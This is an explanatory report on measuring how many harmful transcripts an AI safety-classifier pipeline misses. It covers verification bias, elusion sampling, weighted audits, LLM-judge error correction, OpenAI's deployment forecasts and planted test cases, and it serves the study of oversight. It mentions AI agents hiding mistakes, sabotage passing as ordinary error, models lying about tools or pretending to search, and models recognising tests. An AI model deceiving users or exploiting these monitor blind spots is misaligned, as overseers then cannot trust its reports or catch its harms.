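By the fourth turn the classifier was wrong more than half the time but called only 1.5% of the conversations benign, so a classifier error does not necessarily mean that a harmful conversation was labelled harmless. When it confused one harm with another, about two thirds of the time it chose "unlicensed practice", a category that includes requests for prescription doses. Some of those labels may be reasonable, because the later messages looked increasingly like such requests while the correct answer remained the category of the opening question.

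The 0.9% miss rate in the first row matches Claude Sonnet's in the earlier test, but Sheoran and Hao describe the classifier as GPT-4.1-mini, which missed 5.4% of nearly the same questions in that test. This makes the rise in misses at the second turn uncertain, though the miss rate is low at every turn.

The low miss rates may not carry over to ordinary traffic. GPT-4.1-mini also flagged 45% of 100 harmless questions, and a classifier that flags so readily will miss few harms. Every conversation in the four-turn test was an attack, often with obvious pressure. A transcript in which an agent hides a mistake gives a classifier fewer signs of harm to detect.

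The effect of a wrong harm label depends on how the pipeline uses it. Sheoran and Hao used the classifier's label to add a warning to the user's message before the chatbot answered. This cut unsafe answers at the fourth turn from 78.8% to 26.6%, even though about half the warnings named the wrong harm. But if a company sends cases labeled "sabotage" to a reviewer and counts those labeled "ordinary mistake" without reading them, sabotage labeled as an ordinary mistake goes unread, just as it would if labeled "harmless".

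## Can the missed cases be counted?

If people check only the transcripts that a pipeline flags, they can measure its precision but not its recall, which also depends on how many harmful transcripts it cleared. In the invented cascade, reviewers would read about 585 flagged transcripts and find about 85 harmful ones, so precision is about 15%. They would see the same evidence whether the pipeline had cleared no harmful transcripts (100% recall), 14.5, as in the example (85.5% recall), or 1,400 (under 6% recall).

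Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that no statistical method can give a useful upper limit on the number of misses using labels only from flagged items. Suppose the limit has to be correct at least 95% of the time, whatever the true number of misses. If every cleared item were harmful, the method would still receive the same labels and give the same limit, which would be correct only if it were as large as the whole cleared pool. To get a useful limit, someone has to read cleared transcripts.

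### Verification bias

Medical screening has the same problem. Doctors give the definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly to patients with an abnormal screening result. Researchers who calculate recall from the biopsied patients alone will usually overstate it, an error known as verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had unrecognized verification bias.

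Begg and Greenes proposed a correction in 1983. It takes the disease rate among verified patients with a given test result and applies it to everyone with that result. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an invented cancer screening of 500 people:

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
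| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancers found by biopsy | 50 | 5 |
| Estimated cancers in the whole group | 66.7 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so the five cancers found among them represent about 50. The corrected recall is 66.7 out of 116.7, or 57%.

The correction assumes that only the scan result affected who had a biopsy. If doctors chose the 40 patients because of other worrying symptoms, 5 in 40 is too high a rate for the rest. A company that reads cleared transcripts only after a user complains has the same problem. With several stages, the correction also needs a separate rate for each combination of results. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes such an extension to three screening tests.

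The correction is also very unstable when the biopsies find few missed cancers. If they had found two instead of five, the corrected recall would have been 77%. With one it would have been 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a real study of a human papillomavirus test that reported a corrected recall of 100%, and calculate that finding one missed case would have lowered it to 70%. They conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate for screening programs, which are designed to miss few cases. The same problem would arise with a good safety classifier, because it would also miss few cases.

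### Auditing what stage one cleared

Stage one of the invented cascade clears 949,910 transcripts, of which 5 are harmful, or one in 190,000. Suppose the company reads a random 10,000 of them. Each harmful transcript in the sample would count as about 95 misses among all the cleared transcripts. The table assumes the company already knows that 95 of the escalated transcripts are harmful.

| Harmful transcripts found | Chance of this result | Estimated misses | Estimated stage-one recall |
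|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 5% | 95 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 190 | 33% |

The true recall is 95%, but this audit can't produce an estimate close to that, because a single transcript changes the estimated recall from perfect to very poor.

An audit that finds no harmful transcripts still sets an upper limit on the misses. If a share p of the pool is harmful, the chance of finding none in n random draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is about 3/n (the "rule of three"). For 10,000 reviews the limit is 0.03%, or about 285 transcripts in the pool. Stage one could therefore have caught as few as 95 of 380 harmful transcripts, a recall of 25%.

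The company would need to read about 570,000 transcripts from a continuing stream of traffic to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss at a rate of one in 190,000. At three minutes each, that would take 28,500 hours. In this fixed batch, where nobody reads the same transcript twice, about 428,000 would be enough, which is still 45% of the pool.

The company could make a weaker claim about recall. The next table shows how many randomly chosen cases it would have to review, without finding a miss, to support a given recall at 95% confidence. Because the pool contains five misses, a large audit will probably find at least one and fail to support the claim.

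| Stage-one recall of at least | Reviews needed, with no finds | Chance that the audit finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 29,000 | 86% |
| 80% | about 111,000 | 54% |
| 90% | about 226,000 | 26% |
| 95% | about 373,000 | 8% |

Choosing transcripts more cleverly can't reduce these numbers by much if the guarantee has to hold wherever the misses are. Suppose an audit approves stage one at least 95% of the time when there are no misses, and at most 5% of the time when there are five or more. By a theorem of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, such an audit has to read at least 171,000 cleared transcripts on average when there are no misses, even if the auditors use what they have read so far to choose the next transcript.

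The transcripts that stage two clears are much easier to audit. On average, 9.5 of the roughly 49,500 are harmful, or one in 5,200, so reading 10,000 would probably turn up one or two. A company with a limited budget can learn more from these transcripts about how often the pipeline makes mistakes, but nothing about stage one's misses.

### Elusion samples in legal review

Lawyers who search large collections for documents relevant to a case must also show that they haven't missed too many. They read a random sample of the documents the search rejected and report the elusion, the share of rejected documents that are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes that a sample of 2,399 documents gives a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence, and that this led to "an odd fixation on the number 2399" in the field. *The eDiscovery Medicine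 Show* (2021) argues that talk of margins and confidence levels obscures a plainer description, "a random sample of size 2,400".

A two-point margin is too wide to be useful for rare harms. In the invented pool, two points is about 19,000 transcripts, or 190 times the number of harmful transcripts in all the traffic. If the company read 2,399 cleared transcripts and found nothing, there could still be about 1,190 misses by the rule of three, and stage-one recall could be as low as 7%. Elusion can also be very low when recall is poor. A program that cleared all one million transcripts would have an elusion of 0.01% and a recall of zero.

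The method works well when relevant items are common. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example with 100,000 sentences, of which a search flags 30,000. Reviewers read 300 of the 70,000 unflagged sentences and find nothing relevant, so the search missed at most 853 relevant sentences. They also read 500 flagged sentences and find 100 relevant ones, so the search caught at least 4,983. With 95% confidence that both limits hold, recall is at least 4,983 out of 5,836, or 85%. This takes only 800 reviews because about 6% of the sentences are relevant. At the invented base rate of 0.01%, there would be hundreds of times fewer relevant items.

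### Reading suspicious transcripts more often

A company can make a small audit more productive by reviewing more of the transcripts that stage one almost flagged. To avoid overstating the misses, it weights each find by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated misses = sum of 1 / (chance of selection) over the harmful transcripts found.

Suppose the 20,000 highest-scoring cleared transcripts contain four of the five misses, and the company divides its 10,000 reviews as follows:

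| | Highest-scoring 20,000 | Remaining 929,910 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed harms | 4 | 1 |
| Transcripts reviewed | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance of selection | 40% | 0.2% |
| Misses that each find represents | 2.5 | 465 |
| Chance of at least one find | 87% | 0.2% |

The chance of finding a miss rises from 5% to 87%. Over many audits, the estimates would average five misses, the correct number. But a single audit would almost never find the low-scoring miss, and if it did, the estimate would jump by 465.

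Weighted sampling raises the upper limit on misses. If 2,000 reviews of low-scoring transcripts find no misses, the upper limit for that group is about 1,395 by the rule of three, compared with 285 for the whole pool after a uniform audit of 10,000 that finds none. Weighted sampling therefore depends on the score to predict where the misses are. GuardChain's light classifier scored many unfamiliar attacks as clearly harmless, so an audit guided by its scores would have mostly avoided them. A score from a different kind of classifier would be a better guide, because that classifier is less likely to make the same confident errors.

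Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, use weighted sampling to choose a threshold that meets a recall target. Their method, SUPG, was built for tasks such as finding the few frames with hummingbirds in months of video. The user sets a target, say 90% recall with at most a 5% chance of falling short, and a budget for expensive labels. SUPG then works in four steps:

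1. A cheap model scores every item.
2. SUPG draws a random sample for labeling, with the chance of selection based mainly on the square root of the score.
3. It estimates recall at each possible threshold, weighting the labeled items to undo the uneven sampling.
4. It raises the recall target to allow for sampling error, picks the highest threshold that meets the raised target, and returns everything above it, along with any positive items found in the sample.

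The square root keeps the sample from relying too heavily on the scores. An item with a score of 0.81 is 9 times as likely to enter the sample as one with a score of 0.01, whereas sampling in proportion to the scores would make it 81 times as likely. SUPG also spreads a tenth of the selection probability evenly over all items, so every item has some chance of selection, and no case found in the sample can count for more than ten times what it would in a uniform sample of the same size.

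Simpler methods label a uniform sample and choose the threshold that meets the target on that sample. In the tests, they missed their targets up to 80% of the time. Allowing for sampling error can make uniform sampling reliable, but it still wastes most of the labels on negative items. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) repeats both criticisms and reports that SUPG gave better precision for the same recall target on six datasets.

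SUPG could help a company set stage one's threshold, but its guarantee is less certain for very rare harms. Kang and colleagues rely on a normal approximation, which they found adequate for samples of more than 100 items. In the datasets they describe, between 0.1% and 4% of items were positive. At a base rate of 0.01%, a sample might contain only a few harmful transcripts, and the approximation could fail. When the labels contain little information, SUPG also tends to protect recall by lowering the threshold, so the costly second stage would have to read many more transcripts.

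### An LLM judge as the auditor

If people can't read 570,000 transcripts, a company might use an LLM judge instead. But the judge's false alarms can easily outnumber the misses it is meant to count. A judge with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would flag about 950 harmless transcripts and 4.5 harmful ones in the cleared pool. A company that treated every flag as a miss would count 954 misses instead of 5.

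Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this kind of error in 1978. It uses the medical terms sensitivity, which is recall, and specificity, the share of harmless items that the test correctly clears. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the rate of flags combines correct flags and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

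Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

On the full million transcripts, the judge would flag 90 harmful and about 1,000 harmless ones, an observed rate of about 0.109%. With the exact sensitivity and specificity, the formula recovers the true rate of 0.01%. But a tiny error in the specificity ruins the result:

| False positive rate the company assumes | Corrected number of harmful transcripts |
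|---|---|
| 0.09% | 211 |
| 0.10% (correct) | 100 |
| 0.11% | −11, reported as 0 |

To measure the false positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points, the company would need people to label about 384,000 harmless transcripts. That is nearly as much work as the audit the judge was meant to replace, and the reviewers would have to make almost no mistakes.

Recent work on LLM judges has mostly dealt with more common outcomes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add confidence intervals that include the uncertainty about the judge's error rates, and show how to divide the human labels between positive and negative examples to make the interval narrower. In one of their examples, about 200 labeled examples are enough for an interval less than ten percentage points wide. That is narrow enough to compare two chatbots' accuracy, but ten percentage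 points is a thousand times the invented base rate. Their analysis also gives the true rate below which a judge's raw rate is too high and above which it is too low. For the judge in this example, that threshold is about 1% of transcripts being harmful.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. It also considers PPI++, which starts with the rate in a human-labeled sample and adjusts it using the difference between the judge's rates on the test data and on that sample. This avoids estimating specificity directly, but at a base rate of 0.01%, a random human-labeled sample of 10,000 would contain only one harmful transcript on average.

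The correction can easily reduce an estimate to zero. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge classified pairs of reviewers' comments as similar or dissimilar, and was correct on 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs. At that estimated specificity of 96.8%, the correction turns any observed rate below 3.2% into zero.

The opposite failure is a judge that flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while human review found 23 distinct defects. With an observed rate of zero, the Rogan-Gladen formula can't give a positive estimate. The gate failed mainly because the software didn't use the LLM judge's notes or scores to decide whether a conversation passed. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about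 a suspected bug in 125. These were test conversations with one ordering system, so the figures shouldn't be applied to safety judges, but a company could also build a safety system that ignores its judge's output.

An LLM judge is more useful for finding misses than for counting them. In the invented pool, people could read the 954 transcripts that the judge flagged and confirm the 4.5 harmful ones, so false alarms would only add reading time. The judge would use about 19 million units if it needed as many per transcript as stage two, compared with 2 million for the whole cascade, so it makes more sense as an occasional check. The confirmed misses would show that stage-one recall is at most about 95.5%. Recall could be lower by an unknown amount, because the judge may miss the same transcripts as stage one.

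### OpenAI's estimates of rare violations

OpenAI has published estimates of very rare events in its own traffic. For the GPT-5.4 system card, it took conversations broadly representative of recent GPT-5.2 use, had GPT-5.4 write a new final response to each, and labeled the responses automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's responses would not violate its harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000 responses. The estimate does not account for the other safeguards around the model.

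In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) later compared such forecasts with about 700,000 conversations from after the release. They had improved the method by then, so the harassment forecast below differs from the one in the card. All rates are per 100,000 responses.

| | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.2 |
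|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Made-up facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Using a browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

The forecasts were useful for behavior that changed a lot, such as lying about tools, but they could be far off. Across all 20 categories, they were no more accurate than assuming GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

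The labeling is the more serious limitation for counting missed cases. GPT-5 graders labeled both the forecast responses and the real ones, so close agreement between the two would show that the forecast was good, but not that the graders found every violation. Williams and colleagues say the graders were validated but may be imperfect.

A low measured rate limits how many false alarms a grader can have raised. The extremism grader flagged 4.6 responses per 100,000, so its false positive rate on this traffic can't be much above 0.0046%, far lower than that of the judge in the invented audit. But the grader could still have missed many violations. If every flag was correct and it caught half of the violations, the true rate was 9.2 per 100,000. People could check the roughly 32 flagged responses in an afternoon, but to estimate recall they would also need to check a sample of the unflagged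 ones.

Williams and colleagues also searched for new kinds of misbehavior and concluded that none affected more than about 0.003% of responses. They explicitly assume that their search finds every new kind that appears at least ten times in the sample, but they have limited evidence for this. The search would have found the browser trick before the release of GPT-5.1, but that is one fairly common behavior. The graders can also recognize several kinds of deception only when the model's written reasoning shows what it is doing. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of 1 million, however good the graders are.

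### Planted test cases

To make up for the shortage of harmful examples, a company can add transcripts with known harms to the traffic and count how many the pipeline flags, much as researchers added mammograms with cancer to radiologists' normal work. If stage one flags 285 of 300 planted transcripts, its recall on them is 95%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The test needs 300 labeled transcripts instead of hundreds of thousands, and the company can repeat it whenever it changes the pipeline.

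The result applies only to harms that someone imagined or had already seen. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make this limit explicit in what they call stress tests. A fixed procedure generates variants of known items, for example by paraphrasing them, and the test checks whether the classifier still catches them. If the classifier catches one randomly chosen variant of each of 300 items, we can be 97.5% confident that it would miss at most 1.2% of such variants. The guarantee doesn't cover variants that another procedure would produce. Because recall can differ greatly between kinds of harm, a planted set of familiar harms can give a high recall figure while the classifier misses most unfamiliar ones.

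Planted cases can also differ from real traffic in style. In tests by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of records from traditional evaluations as tests, but labeled only 5.4% of real conversations that way. It often relied on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Such artificial transcripts might be easier or harder for a safety classifier to judge than real ones, so a company should build planted cases by making small changes to real transcripts where possible.

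Results on difficult, hand-picked cases are also a poor guide to how often something happens in practice. GPT-5.4 produced no violations on OpenAI's hand-picked prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, but the graders found 11.4 per 100,000 responses in real traffic. In the 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by at least half between models, the hand-picked prompts predicted the direction of the change 7 times, and forecasts from representative traffic did so 12 times.

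When a random audit finds a missed case, the company can add similar transcripts to the planted set and retrain stage one to catch them. It then needs a fresh random sample to measure the new version's recall, because the old sample helped shape the classifier and would make recall look better than it is.
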